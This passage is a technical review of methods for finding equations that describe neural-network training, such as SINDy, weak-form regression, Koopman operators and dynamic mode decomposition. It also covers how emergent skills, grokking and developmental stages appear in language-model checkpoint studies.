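Searches up to December 2026 found no study that used sparse or symbolic regression to extract an equation for grokking or for the onset of a skill. Some related work uses linear rules. For example, *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) uses them to compare transformers that grok with transformers that don't. The closest use of SINDy is in *Learning Gradient Flow* (Norman, Maute and colleagues, 2026), which models the weights rather than any behavior. It aims to save computing time by predicting some training steps instead of running them.

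One of their test problems was a small neural network with 825 weights, trained with Adam to calculate how an elastic block deforms under a twisting force. The program ran 35 ordinary steps, recorded the gradients, and fitted a linear rule that predicts the gradient from the current weights. It used this rule in place of the true gradient for the next 15 steps, then repeated the cycle. Recording the gradients avoids estimating derivatives from noisy readings. After 2,000 steps, the energy being minimized had reached −7.60, compared with −7.79 for ordinary Adam.

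When Norman and colleagues used each rule for 35 steps instead of 15, it repeatedly drove the energy up, and ordinary training had to bring it back down. An equation that fails within a few dozen steps is far from one that predicts a skill thousands of steps ahead. It also isn't a compact description, because the library has 826 candidate terms (a constant and one per weight) and each fit has only 35 readings, so many sets of coefficients would fit equally well. Norman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say they want predictions, not an equation to interpret.

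They had more success on a structural design problem that did not involve a neural network. The problem's 13,824 variables moved almost entirely within a two-dimensional subspace over each short stretch, and a linear rule in two variables could replace 50 of every 70 steps. They recalculated the subspace each time, so this doesn't show that two fixed variables describe the whole run.

### How noisy is a slope?

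SINDy needs rates of change, which are hard to measure accurately from test scores. If a network can answer half of all possible questions, its score on 1,000 fresh questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1000), or about 0.016. A logistic curve with r = 0.01 is steepest at this point, where it rises by 0.0025 per step. The difference between two scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 × 0.016, or about 0.022, which is roughly nine times the change in accuracy from one step to the next.

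Taking the readings further apart reduces the error in the slope, because the same reading error is divided by more steps. With a gap of 100 steps, the slope error falls to 0.00022 per step, about 9% of the signal. But the estimate now averages the slope over nearly a quarter of the curve's 439-step rise from 10% to 90%. At the midpoint, this averaging lowers the estimated slope by only 2%, but a gap as long as the whole rise would lower it by 27%.

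Reusing the same questions reduces the noise further. With fresh questions, one test may happen to be harder than the other, and the difference in scores then reflects luck as well as learning. With the same questions, only those whose result changes affect the difference. The table assumes that no question goes from right to wrong:

| Gap between readings | Questions | Standard error as a share of the true slope |
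|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Fresh | 890% |
| 1 step | Same | 63% |
| 100 steps | Fresh | 9% |
| 100 steps | Same | 5% |

The benefit is greatest for measurements taken close together, where few answers change. Some answers still flip back and forth, which adds noise. An unusually easy set of questions is easy at every measurement, so the whole curve may be slightly too high even if its slopes are accurate.

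The slope is harder to measure at the start of the curve than in the middle. At an accuracy of 1%, with fresh questions and a gap of 100 steps, the error is about 45% of the slope. At an accuracy of 0.1%, the error is larger than the slope. Forecasts of when the behavior will emerge depend most on this early growth, where the data are noisiest. It can help to measure the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, which usually varies less between questions than a right-or-wrong score and can show growth long before accuracy does.

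Brunton and colleagues also describe a version of SINDy that predicts the next reading from the current one, without using the derivative. The difficulty remains when readings are closely spaced. In the logistic example, the coefficient of x becomes 1.01 instead of 0.01, and the growth rate is the small difference between 1.01 and 1.

Besides sampling error, small-batch training adds noise by moving the network's actual skill up and down from step to step. A longer test measures these movements more accurately but does not remove them.

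### Noise in the candidates

Random errors in the slopes tend to average out over many readings, but errors in x do not, because x also appears in the library. Brunton and colleagues' noise model assumes relatively clean readings of x and noisy derivatives. When a user calculates the derivatives from test scores, errors in the scores affect both x and the derivatives.

Take a network stuck at 30% accuracy, tested on fresh questions every h steps. A score that is high by luck will usually be followed by a lower one. If the user calculates each slope from one reading to the next and regresses it on the earlier reading, the result tends toward

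dx/dt = −(x − 0.3)/h

This looks like a stable state at 30% that the network returns to after any deviation. The apparent pull comes entirely from errors in the test readings, and its strength depends only on the spacing of the checkpoints. A centered difference avoids this false pull if the errors are independent between readings, because it uses the readings before and after the one used in the library terms.

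Even then, a second bias remains, because noise spreads out the readings of x and so flattens their relation to the slope. In a straight-line fit, the noise multiplies the coefficient of x by V/(V + s²), where V is the variance of the true values and s² is the variance of the noise. If the true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 2% and each test has 1,000 fresh questions, this factor is 0.77, so a growth rate of 0.01 comes out as about 0.0077. The fit adds a small positive constant to make up the difference, which can make the predicted onset far too early, as the first table showed.

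Larger tests fix this, but adding checkpoints doesn't, because every new reading has the same kind of error. When the metric is accuracy, the user can also calculate s² from the number of questions and correct for it. This correction is harder when the source of the noise is unknown.

### Smoothing, averaging and resampling

The simplest remedy is to smooth the curve before taking its slope. A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a low-degree polynomial to the readings in a moving window and uses the polynomial's slope. With a straight line and 101 readings one step apart, each still using 1,000 fresh questions, the error in the steepest slope falls to about 2%. This takes 101,000 answers, and the filter flattens any feature narrower than its window. Brunton and colleagues instead penalize variation in the estimated derivative.

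Averaging over seeds is riskier. Averaging ten runs reduces independent noise by a factor of about three, but the runs may have different onsets. If two identical logistic curves reach 50% a thousand steps apart, their average climbs to 50%, almost stops for several hundred steps, and climbs again. At its slowest in this pause, the average rises by 0.00007 per step, whereas each network rises by 0.0025 per step at 50%. Regression on the average would suggest a near-resting state at 50% that neither network had. The onsets of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers varied threefold, so their average curve would mostly reflect the spread in onsets.

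It is better to estimate slopes within each run and fit one equation to all the runs together. This keeps the rises sharp but assumes that every seed follows the same equation. That assumption fails for the two-weight network unless the library includes the conserved difference between its squared weights.

Ensemble methods repeat the regression on many random subsets of the readings or candidate terms, then count how often each term appears in the fitted equation. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) presents them as a way to express uncertainty about both the terms and the forecasts. A term that appears in 95 of 100 fits is stable but may still be wrong. The false pull toward 30% accuracy would appear in nearly every fit, because the same bias affects all the subsets.

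### Removing the derivative

The weak form of SINDy avoids estimating slopes at single moments. It takes a window of training from step a to step b and a smooth weighting function φ(t), called a test function, that equals zero at both ends. Multiplying dx/dt = f(x) by φ and integrating over the window gives

∫ φ (dx/dt) dt = ∫ φ f(x) dt

By the product rule, φ(dx/dt) equals d(φx)/dt − xφ′, where φ′ is the derivative of φ. The integral of d(φx)/dt is φ(b)x(b) − φ(a)x(a), which is zero because φ vanishes at both ends. For the library 1, x and x², this leaves

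−∫ φ′x dt = c₀ ∫ φ dt + c₁ ∫ φx dt + c₂ ∫ φx² dt

The derivative now applies to φ, which the user chose and can differentiate exactly. Each window gives one linear equation for the three coefficients, and the algorithm then applies least squares and the cutoff as before. *From STLS to Projection-based Dictionary Selection in Sparse Regression for System Identification* (2025) replaces the integrals with sums over the readings and uses test functions of the form (t − a)^p(b − t)^q.

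With p = q = 1, the left side is proportional to the slope of the best straight line through the window. For 101 readings around the steepest point, its error is therefore about 2%, the same as with smoothing. But smoothing blurs only the slope, whereas the weak form also averages the candidates on the right side over the same window with matching weights, so the averaging introduces no error of its own. The user can therefore widen the window, and at 200 steps the noise falls below 1%.

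The method still needs enough readings to approximate the integrals. Checkpoints 500 steps apart would miss most of a 439-step rise, regardless of the test function. Very wide windows mix early and late stages of learning, which makes the candidates harder to tell apart. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* recommends localized test functions because they preserve some time resolution, and *Weak SINDy* (2020) found that placing them near steep changes improves recovery. Noise in x still biases the x² term, because squaring a noisy reading adds s² on average.

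*Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations* (2020) credits the weak form with "orders of magnitude better robustness to noise", but the choice of test function matters. *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026) compared three versions of SINDy on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, at noise levels of up to 30%. With 200 fits per version, ordinary SINDy and a weak version with bump-shaped test functions each produced 12 unstable equations, while a weak version with wave-based test functions produced none.

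Another way to avoid derivatives is to simulate each candidate equation and compare the resulting curve with the readings. Lee, Trask and Stinis (2021) do this in *Structure-preserving Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Data-driven Modeling*, adjusting the coefficients by gradient descent. On simulated data from the Lorenz system, they recovered a coefficient of 28 as 27.9999, but they still had to delete small coefficients during fitting to get the right terms. The approach suits widely spaced checkpoints, but every adjustment requires another simulation, and they used 1,600 training trajectories for the Lorenz system.

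### Recovery tests with known answers

Simulated systems let us check these methods against a known equation, which they can recover closely from clean data. The NGC-Learn tutorial simulates the Lorenz system for 2,000 time steps without noise, and ordinary SINDy finds exactly the right terms. It estimates the largest coefficient as 27.83, while the true value is 28.

In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) tested SINDy and PySR, a symbolic regression program, on a three-variable model of the atmosphere. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how many of its terms and coefficients were right. Without noise, both methods scored at least 0.99 on the model's more complex motions once they had about 2,100 readings. With 10% noise and derivatives estimated by finite differences, SINDy scored 0.30 on a large repeating cycle, and 0.55 and 0.44 on two chaotic motions.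 Smoothing raised the noise level at which the methods failed but did not prevent failure.

When the atmospheric model had settled into a resting state, neither method scored above 0.25, even with 10,000 clean readings. A long training plateau poses much the same problem, because thousands of checkpoints from it may add almost no information about the rise that follows. A training run also usually passes through its rise only once, whereas the atmospheric model revisits similar states many times.

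Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, studied a system that, like a training run, moves from one steady state to another. It was a model of bacteria adjusting to a change in nutrients, with three variables and three equations. They changed each reading at random by up to 5% of its value and ran PySR. Without noise it recovered all three equations, and with noise only one. For the hardest equation, the true right side was

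2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ

where φ and ψ are two of the variables and λ is a quantity calculated from them. With noise, PySR returned 1.410 − λ, and 1.410 is simply the average of λ over the run. Ioannou and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the rates of change, which shrink toward zero as the system settles and leave little signal above the noise.

They then trained a neural ODE, a differential equation whose right side is a neural network, on the noisy data. It can follow a smooth curve without anyone specifying its terms. PySR recovered two of the three equations from the curves this network generated. For the third, it returned 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ. The missing term, λψ, averaged only 0.045, and PySR had compensated by lowering the constant.

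The neural ODE does seem to filter out noise, but some of its improvement over direct regression may have come from more varied data. It was trained on 12 different changes in nutrients, while the direct regression used data from only one. Ioannou and colleagues also supplied λ as an input in all of these tests. When PySR had only the three basic variables, it recovered just one equation, even from clean data. The term that defines λ has the denominator ψ + k, and ψ was on average eight times larger than the constant k. The term was therefore almost equal to φ over the range of the data, and PySR did not recover its true form.

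## Linear operators learned from training runs

SINDy and symbolic regression search for a nonlinear equation in a few chosen variables. The methods in this section use a linear equation and rely on finding the right variables. Unlike sparse regression, they have been used on real training runs, usually with the weights as data.

### The Koopman operator

Let T be one step of training, which turns the weights w into T(w), and let g be any observable, such as the loss. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new function, which gives the value g will have one step later:

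(Kg)(w) = g(T(w))

K is linear even when T isn't, because the next value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their next values. But K acts on every possible observable, so a complete description usually needs infinitely many. Practical methods look for a small set of observables whose next values are weighted sums of their current values. This is the earlier closure condition with the added requirement that the rule be linear.

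The logistic equation has an observable of this kind. If accuracy x follows dx/dt = 0.01x(1 − x), then the odds z = x/(1 − x) follow dz/dt = 0.01z, so they grow by about 1% per step throughout the run. An observable that K multiplies by a constant is an eigenfunction of K, and the constant is its eigenvalue, which is about 1.01 here. This eigenfunction is easy to find because we know the equation.

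### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) approximates K from measurements. The user records a list of numbers x at successive steps and stacks the lists as the columns of two matrices, the second one step ahead of the first:

Z = [x(0), x(1), …, x(m−1)],  Z′ = [x(1), x(2), …, x(m)]

The matrix A = Z′Z⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z, maps each column to the next with the smallest total squared error. Its eigenvalues describe how patterns in the data change. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.99 shrinks by 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps, while one with eigenvalue 1.01 doubles in about 70. A complex pair produces oscillation, so 0.99 ± 0.1i gives a cycle of about 62 steps whose amplitude halves every 139 steps.

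Plain DMD uses the measurements as they are, so it won't convert accuracy to odds. If a user fits it to accuracy in the logistic run above, using only the steps where accuracy climbs from 0.01% to 1%, the fitted growth factor is about 1.01 per step. The fitted model predicts 50% accuracy at about step 855, fairly close to the true step of 921, but at step 1,381, when the true accuracy is 99%, it predicts around 9,000%. Users can add nonlinear functions of the data, or add time delays by stacking several past readings in each column to stand in for unmeasured variables.

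### Replacing gradient steps with a matrix

Dogra and Redman used fitted operators to skip gradient steps, a method they call Koopman training. Their first network had 152 weights and biases and learned to solve a differential equation. They recorded the weights from step 35,000 to step 45,000 of a 60,000-step run, fitted the operator, and used it to update the weights in place of the optimizer. A single matrix for the whole network would have taken more computation than ordinary training, so they fitted a separate small matrix to the weights entering each neuron.

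Their second network had 16,750 weights and biases and classified MNIST digits. They fitted it on the third to fifth passes through the data and predicted the next two, or 1,876 steps. The table gives medians for progress and speed:

| Network | Optimizer | Runs in which the loss fell | Progress per step, relative to the optimizer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98 times |
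| Equation solver | Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132 times |
| Equation solver | Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141 times |
| Digit classifier | Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15 times |

The predicted weights were also accurate. In the ten best-predicted solver networks trained with Adadelta, the median error was 0.44% of the distance a weight had moved.

The speedup applies only to the steps the operator replaced. Even if the operator replaced every step after 45,000 and took no time, the whole solver run would be only a quarter shorter. Most weights trained with Adadelta were also moving in nearly straight lines by then, so simple extrapolation might have worked about as well. The digit classifier is better evidence for the operator because its weights followed curves.

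Dogra and Redman expect the method to work once the weights have entered the basin of a minimum, the region from which training leads to that minimum. They warn that it may be inadequate near initialization. Norman and colleagues used their linear rule from the start of training, and it failed within a few dozen steps.

### Weights that move together

*The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training* (Turjeman, Berkov et al., 2022) found that DMD failed under more ordinary conditions. It could reproduce the training of a simple image classifier, but not with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the images. Augmentation changes the data at every pass, so no single matrix describes all the steps. DMD also failed on ResNet-18, a standard image network, even without augmentation.

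They proposed correlation mode decomposition instead. It samples 1,000 weights, groups those whose histories are strongly correlated, and picks one reference weight per group. Every other weight joins the group it matches best and follows

wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ wᵣ(t) + bᵢ

where wᵣ is the reference weight, and aᵢ and bᵢ are constants. Three groups were enough for a network with 94,000 parameters that told cats from dogs. In ResNet-18, the rebuilt network's test accuracy hardly depended on the number of groups and was highest with two.

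This is good evidence that weights share a few time profiles, but the method has no rule for how a profile continues. It takes the reference curves from the finished run and fits two constants to every weight. Smooth curves can also easily have a high correlation even when they change at different rates. Over 100 epochs, two exponential decays with time constants of 20 and 40 epochs have a correlation of 0.97. Weights in the same group therefore need not obey the same equation.

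### When two training runs are equivalent

In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues use the eigenvalues to compare runs. They start from topological conjugacy. Two training rules T₁ and T₂ are conjugate if some invertible translation h between their states satisfies

h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x))

Two systems are conjugate if an invertible translation between their states makes taking a step and then translating give the same result as translating and then taking a step. For instance, converting accuracy to odds turns logistic growth into exponential growth, so the two are conjugate. Two networks that differ only in the numbering of their hidden neurons are also conjugate, although their lists of weights differ.

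The method relies on a theorem that two systems, each in the basin of a stable resting state, are conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues match. The paper's definition of conjugacy is too weak for this theorem because it requires only that h be continuous in both directions. Under that definition, the rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.25x are conjugate through h(x) = x|x|, even though their eigenvalues differ. Comparing eigenvalues makes sense if h must also be smooth in both directions.

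Eigenvalues estimated from data never match exactly, so Redman and colleagues measure how far apart two sets are. They pair each eigenvalue in one set with one in the other to minimize the total distance between pairs. Then they randomly swap the members of some pairs and measure the distance between the two new sets. If swapping rarely gives a distance as large as the original, the two sets differ systematically.

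They first tried this on two methods known to be equivalent. Mirror descent takes its steps in transformed coordinates, and for one choice of transformation it is equivalent to gradient descent on the logarithms of the variables. On a two-variable problem, 25% of the swaps gave a distance at least as large as the original, so the test did not separate the two methods. For bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval and differs from both methods, none of the swaps gave a distance as large as the original.

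The results for narrow and wide networks are less clear. Redman and colleagues trained networks with 5, 10 and 40 hidden neurons on MNIST and followed the weights leading to the output. The eigenvalues for 40 neurons were closer to those for 10 than to those for 5. They conclude that widening the network from 5 to 40 neurons changes the training dynamics, while going from 10 to 40 mostly adds capacity. But in the swap test, 55% of the swaps between 5 and 40 neurons reached the original distance, which is further from significance than the 25% they had accepted for two equivalent optimizers. A second test, on the distances across 25 seeds, was significant.

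The researchers also varied the number of time delays with network width, using 64 for the narrowest network and 8 for the widest to keep the matrices the same size. The eigenvalues may therefore partly reflect how much history each column held. Wang and colleagues, who built the misfit alarm for grokking, repeated the comparison with four delays at every width. They also found larger differences between widths than between seeds, but did not report how much larger.

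### Transformers that do and do not grok

Redman and colleagues then compared two groups of small transformers learning modular addition. One group trained normally and grokked. In the other, the training program held the weight norm constant at a small value, which made test accuracy rise along with training accuracy. This second group did not grok, in the sense that it generalized without a delay.

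The researchers found distinct eigenvalues for the two groups using only the first 100 training steps, long before the onset, when the groups had almost the same test loss. The constrained transformers had a complex pair on the unit circle, which means a steady oscillation, while the normal ones had a pair outside it, which means a growing one. Training loss fell at different speeds in the two groups, but the eigenvalues still differed when the researchers gave the constrained transformers 200 steps to catch up.

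This is weak evidence that eigenvalues can predict grokking, because the two groups followed different training rules from the first step. The eigenvalues may only reflect the norm constraint, much as one of Howe's probes detected an intervention. A fair test would use identical settings and check whether early eigenvalues separate the seeds that grok from those that don't, or the early onsets from the late ones.

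The fitted matrix can't give the timing of an onset either. An oscillation that grows by 1% per step is 2.7 times larger after 100 steps and about 21,000 times larger after 1,000. A nonlinear effect has to stop this growth well before a typical onset, and the matrix contains no nonlinear terms.

### Why one matrix cannot cover a transition

If a linear rule leaves two states unchanged, it also leaves every state on the line between them unchanged, so a finite linear model can't have two separate resting states. It also can't move a system from one resting state to another, because a deviation that grows by 1% per step keeps growing at that rate forever. The model therefore can't reproduce a skill that leaves a plateau near zero and settles at a ceiling.

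*Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton et al., 2015) applies this argument to any finite linear model that includes the system's original variables. Other observables can extend a linear description to the whole basin of one resting state, but usually no further. In the logistic example, the odds work everywhere except at x = 1, where they become infinite, while their inverse, (1 − x)/x, works at x = 1 but becomes infinite at x = 0.

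Researchers disagreed for some years about whether a better choice of observables could cover several resting states, and one team constructed a smooth example that does. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, proved that such examples are exceptions. Under mild conditions, any continuous translation into a finite-dimensional linear system gives all the resting states the same coordinates, which makes them indistinguishable in the model. Observables learned from data approach the same failure as samples become more numerous and closely spaced, so adding checkpoints will not fix the problem.

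Training can settle a neural network at many different minima. Renumbering 40 hidden neurons gives about 8 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements of the same weights, so each minimum is normally one of that many equivalent minima. Redman and colleagues tried to keep training in one basin. For each seed, they trained ten copies of the network on the same batches in the same order, with starting weights that differed by about 0.1%. The copies of the digit networks ended with nearly the same test loss, which makes a shared basin plausible but doesn't prove it, since separate minima can have equal losses.

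Another objection is that batch noise makes training random, while the theory they use is for deterministic systems. They answer that Koopman theory also covers random systems, where the operator predicts the average next value, and that earlier fitted operators were accurate enough to speed up training and prune networks. An average is adequate for comparing typical behavior, but it obscures when a behavior emerges if the timing varies widely between seeds.

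Even within one basin, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer can change the training rule over time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds that the data can change too. Redman and colleagues analyzed two image networks in windows of 100 steps and saw the fitted operator change. The first window differed most from the rest, and the eigenvalues settled only after about 700 steps.

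### Fitting one window at a time

Much of the recent Koopman work on transformers models changes across layers instead of changes over training. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits DMD to the changes in a model's internal signals from one layer to the next. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) also estimates an operator for each layer, to predict when training will become unstable. In both, the matrix describes how a network processes an input, so its eigenvalues are not rates of learning.

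Wang and colleagues do use training time. For their misfit alarm, they fitted a new operator to each window of 500 steps. Within a window, the fit predicted held-out steps better than assuming that nothing changes from one reading to the next. At a weight decay of 1, its error was 28%, compared with 38% for that assumption. Without weight decay, the errors were 31% and 65%.

Training also seems more sensitive to small weight changes in the windows with poor fits. When the researchers randomly changed the weights by about 1% in such a window, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps differed from the undisturbed run by an average of 9.0 percentage points. The same change in a well-fitted window made a difference of 2.9 points. The comparison used only nine runs.

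Knowing when a network was fragile did not help them control it. In ten runs that would normally grok, they halved the learning rate whenever the alarm went off. This did not reliably make grokking happen earlier, and in one run it prevented grokking altogether, which halving the rate at a fixed or random step never did.

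## Checkpoint studies of language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Few developers release checkpoints from this stage, but the Pythia models have 154 per run and, at the smaller sizes, ten seeds. Researchers can use such checkpoints to examine whether real skills develop regularly enough for a small equation to describe them. The same run can look gradual or sudden depending on what they choose to plot.

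### Sudden skills and the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden abilities result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts the answer only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰:

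| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement in per-token accuracy happens while exact match is close to zero. The final increase in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.99, raises exact match from 0.11 to 0.90.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model. In the GPT-3 family, exact-match accuracy on four-digit addition jumped as models grew, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top answer.

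The same arithmetic applies to a training run, but it doesn't rule out a simple equation. If p follows the logistic equation dp/dt = rp(1 − p), then the exact-match score A = p¹⁰ follows

dA/dt = 10rA(1 − A^0.1)

Both are one-variable equations, and neither has a bifurcation. Per-token accuracy is still the better observable, because the equation for A contains an A^1.1 term that a polynomial library for sparse regression would lack, and because when p is 0.5, a test needs about a thousand questions to expect one correct answer. The multiple-choice score has a worse problem. Many different probabilities give the same score, so the current score can't determine the next one.

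Critics replied that the smooth metrics also have faults. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options and the right answers evenly spread among them, a model that always puts 100% on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves, although neither model knows any answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes a similar point about counting wrong tokens. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The survey also lists tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic.

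The 2024 paper concludes that abilities appear at a certain pretraining loss and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). If this held for individual runs, it would be fairly easy to forecast when a skill appears, because an equation for the loss and a threshold would be enough.

### Onsets that depend on the seed

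*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for onsets in 50 Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. After the first few hundred steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and training ends at step 143,000. In one test, the prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The onset was when the correct token first became the model's most probable choice.

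All ten models at each of the 160-million and 410-million parameter sizes learned to copy this string, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the onset varied between models of the same size trained with different seeds. Three other tests gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people was given something.

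The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, also rose abruptly, so the metric objection doesn't explain these jumps. In one 410-million-parameter model, this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the study.

A logistic curve with a constant growth rate also looks flat at first, but it would rise much earlier. If the probability was 1% at one checkpoint and 60% at the next, the growth rate r would be about 0.005 per step. At that rate, a model that starts by guessing among roughly 50,000 tokens would reach 60% by about step 2,250, which is early in a run of 143,000 steps. Growth must therefore have been much slower at first. Reddy's three-variable model of in-context learning has such a delay, because one part of the circuit can't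 strengthen until another has. An equation for the Pythia curve probably also needs variables for the parts of a circuit.

Baherwani and colleagues found direct evidence about those parts by taking the checkpoint just before the onset and replacing the attention patterns of some heads with those from the next checkpoint. An attention pattern specifies how much each token draws on each earlier token. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered the whole jump in probability. Some improvement was guaranteed because the researchers had picked these heads for their effect on the same prompt, but the full recovery is still strong evidence that the rest of the earlier network could already use the right patterns. In the copying test, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token and to the token to copy.

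The strength of such an attention pattern is a candidate order parameter, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict the skill. The pattern and the skill appear at the same checkpoint, and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to tell whether the pattern began to form earlier.

To study why the timing varies, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task. The input was 16 random bits, and each of 16 outputs was the parity of three of them. The loss dropped suddenly each time the network found the right positions for an output. Networks trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers biased attention toward the right positions, the plateaus between drops disappeared. In a harder version with eight positions per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the network with biased attention solved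 the task in under 1,000.

The plain-language account compares this learning to a search. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. In the experiments, choosing about half the positions was hardest and choosing all 16 was easy. Networks with more attention heads also learned better, perhaps because each head searches separately. This would help explain why larger language models learn earlier, although the Pythia experiments don't test it directly.

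According to the same account, Pythia models of the same size ended with similar training losses but very different skills. Loss alone therefore doesn't determine when a skill appears in a particular run. The tipping point in loss may still hold for an average over many runs or for a benchmark that combines many skills.

Onsets also differed between strings within a single model, and in a test with several strings, only seven of the ten largest models copied them all. A curve averaged over many prompts therefore rises more gradually than the curve for any one prompt, and its slope partly reflects how far apart the onsets are. Fitting an equation to that average carries the same risk as fitting one to an average over seeds.

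### A fairly stable order

The order in which skills appear is more regular than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models on 91 small tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different data (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia). For each task, the researchers recorded when accuracy first passed 80%.

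Copying generally came first, followed by simple changes to letters and words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally multistep problems. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. If the onsets roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models learn a given pair of tasks in the same order about four times out of five.

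The agreement depends heavily on how the researchers define onset. When they measured the time each model took to reach a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, or agreement on about two out of three pairs of tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold mixes the timing of a skill with its final level. A skill that levels off at 82% will pass 80% late even if it starts growing early. The researchers also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so tasks too hard for every model count as agreement.

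Many of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, neither part appeared after the combined task, as expected. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. An equation that strictly requires the parts to come first, like the one fitted to dependent parity tasks, would be wrong in more than a quarter of the 76 cases.

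The researchers also reconstructed a combined task's whole accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks. They represented each task by a function vector, a model's average internal signal while it does the task correctly. To predict the combined task's accuracy at a checkpoint, they used the accuracies of other tasks at the same checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

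This is a good fit across tasks, but it isn't a forecast over time, because the method needs the other tasks' scores at the moment it predicts and can build a function vector only once a model can do the task. Squared correlation is also unaffected by errors in a curve's overall height. When the researchers used only simple tasks to predict the combined ones in the smallest model, the squared correlation rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average error grew from about 20 percentage points to 30.

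Skills can emerge in a stable order even when their onset times are random, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Variation between seeds will rarely make three-step arithmetic appear before copying, for example. In the artificial task of Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, every output was equally hard, so the seed determined the order. The Domino model also predicts an order, but it does so from task frequencies, which nobody knows for these skills.

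### Stages and low-dimensional paths

Researchers can also look for stages in training without first choosing a list of skills. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), using a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss much. For a single weight w with loss w², the weights with loss below ε span a width proportional to ε^½, and the coefficient is the exponent, ½. It is ¼ for the flatter loss w⁴ and zero for a weight that doesn't affect the loss. More complex networks generally have higher coefficients.

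The researchers estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints and marked a stage boundary wherever its curve leveled off. They found five stages:

| Stage | Last step | Fall in loss | Change in coefficient | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 6,500 | 1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 8,500 | 0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
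| 4 | 17,000 | 0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The loss has no clear plateaus between these stages, so the stages would not be visible from the loss curve alone. The future induction heads began to share information near the start of stage 2, thousands of steps before they developed their characteristic attention patterns. A hidden variable of this kind could explain the slow early growth that a one-variable equation misses.

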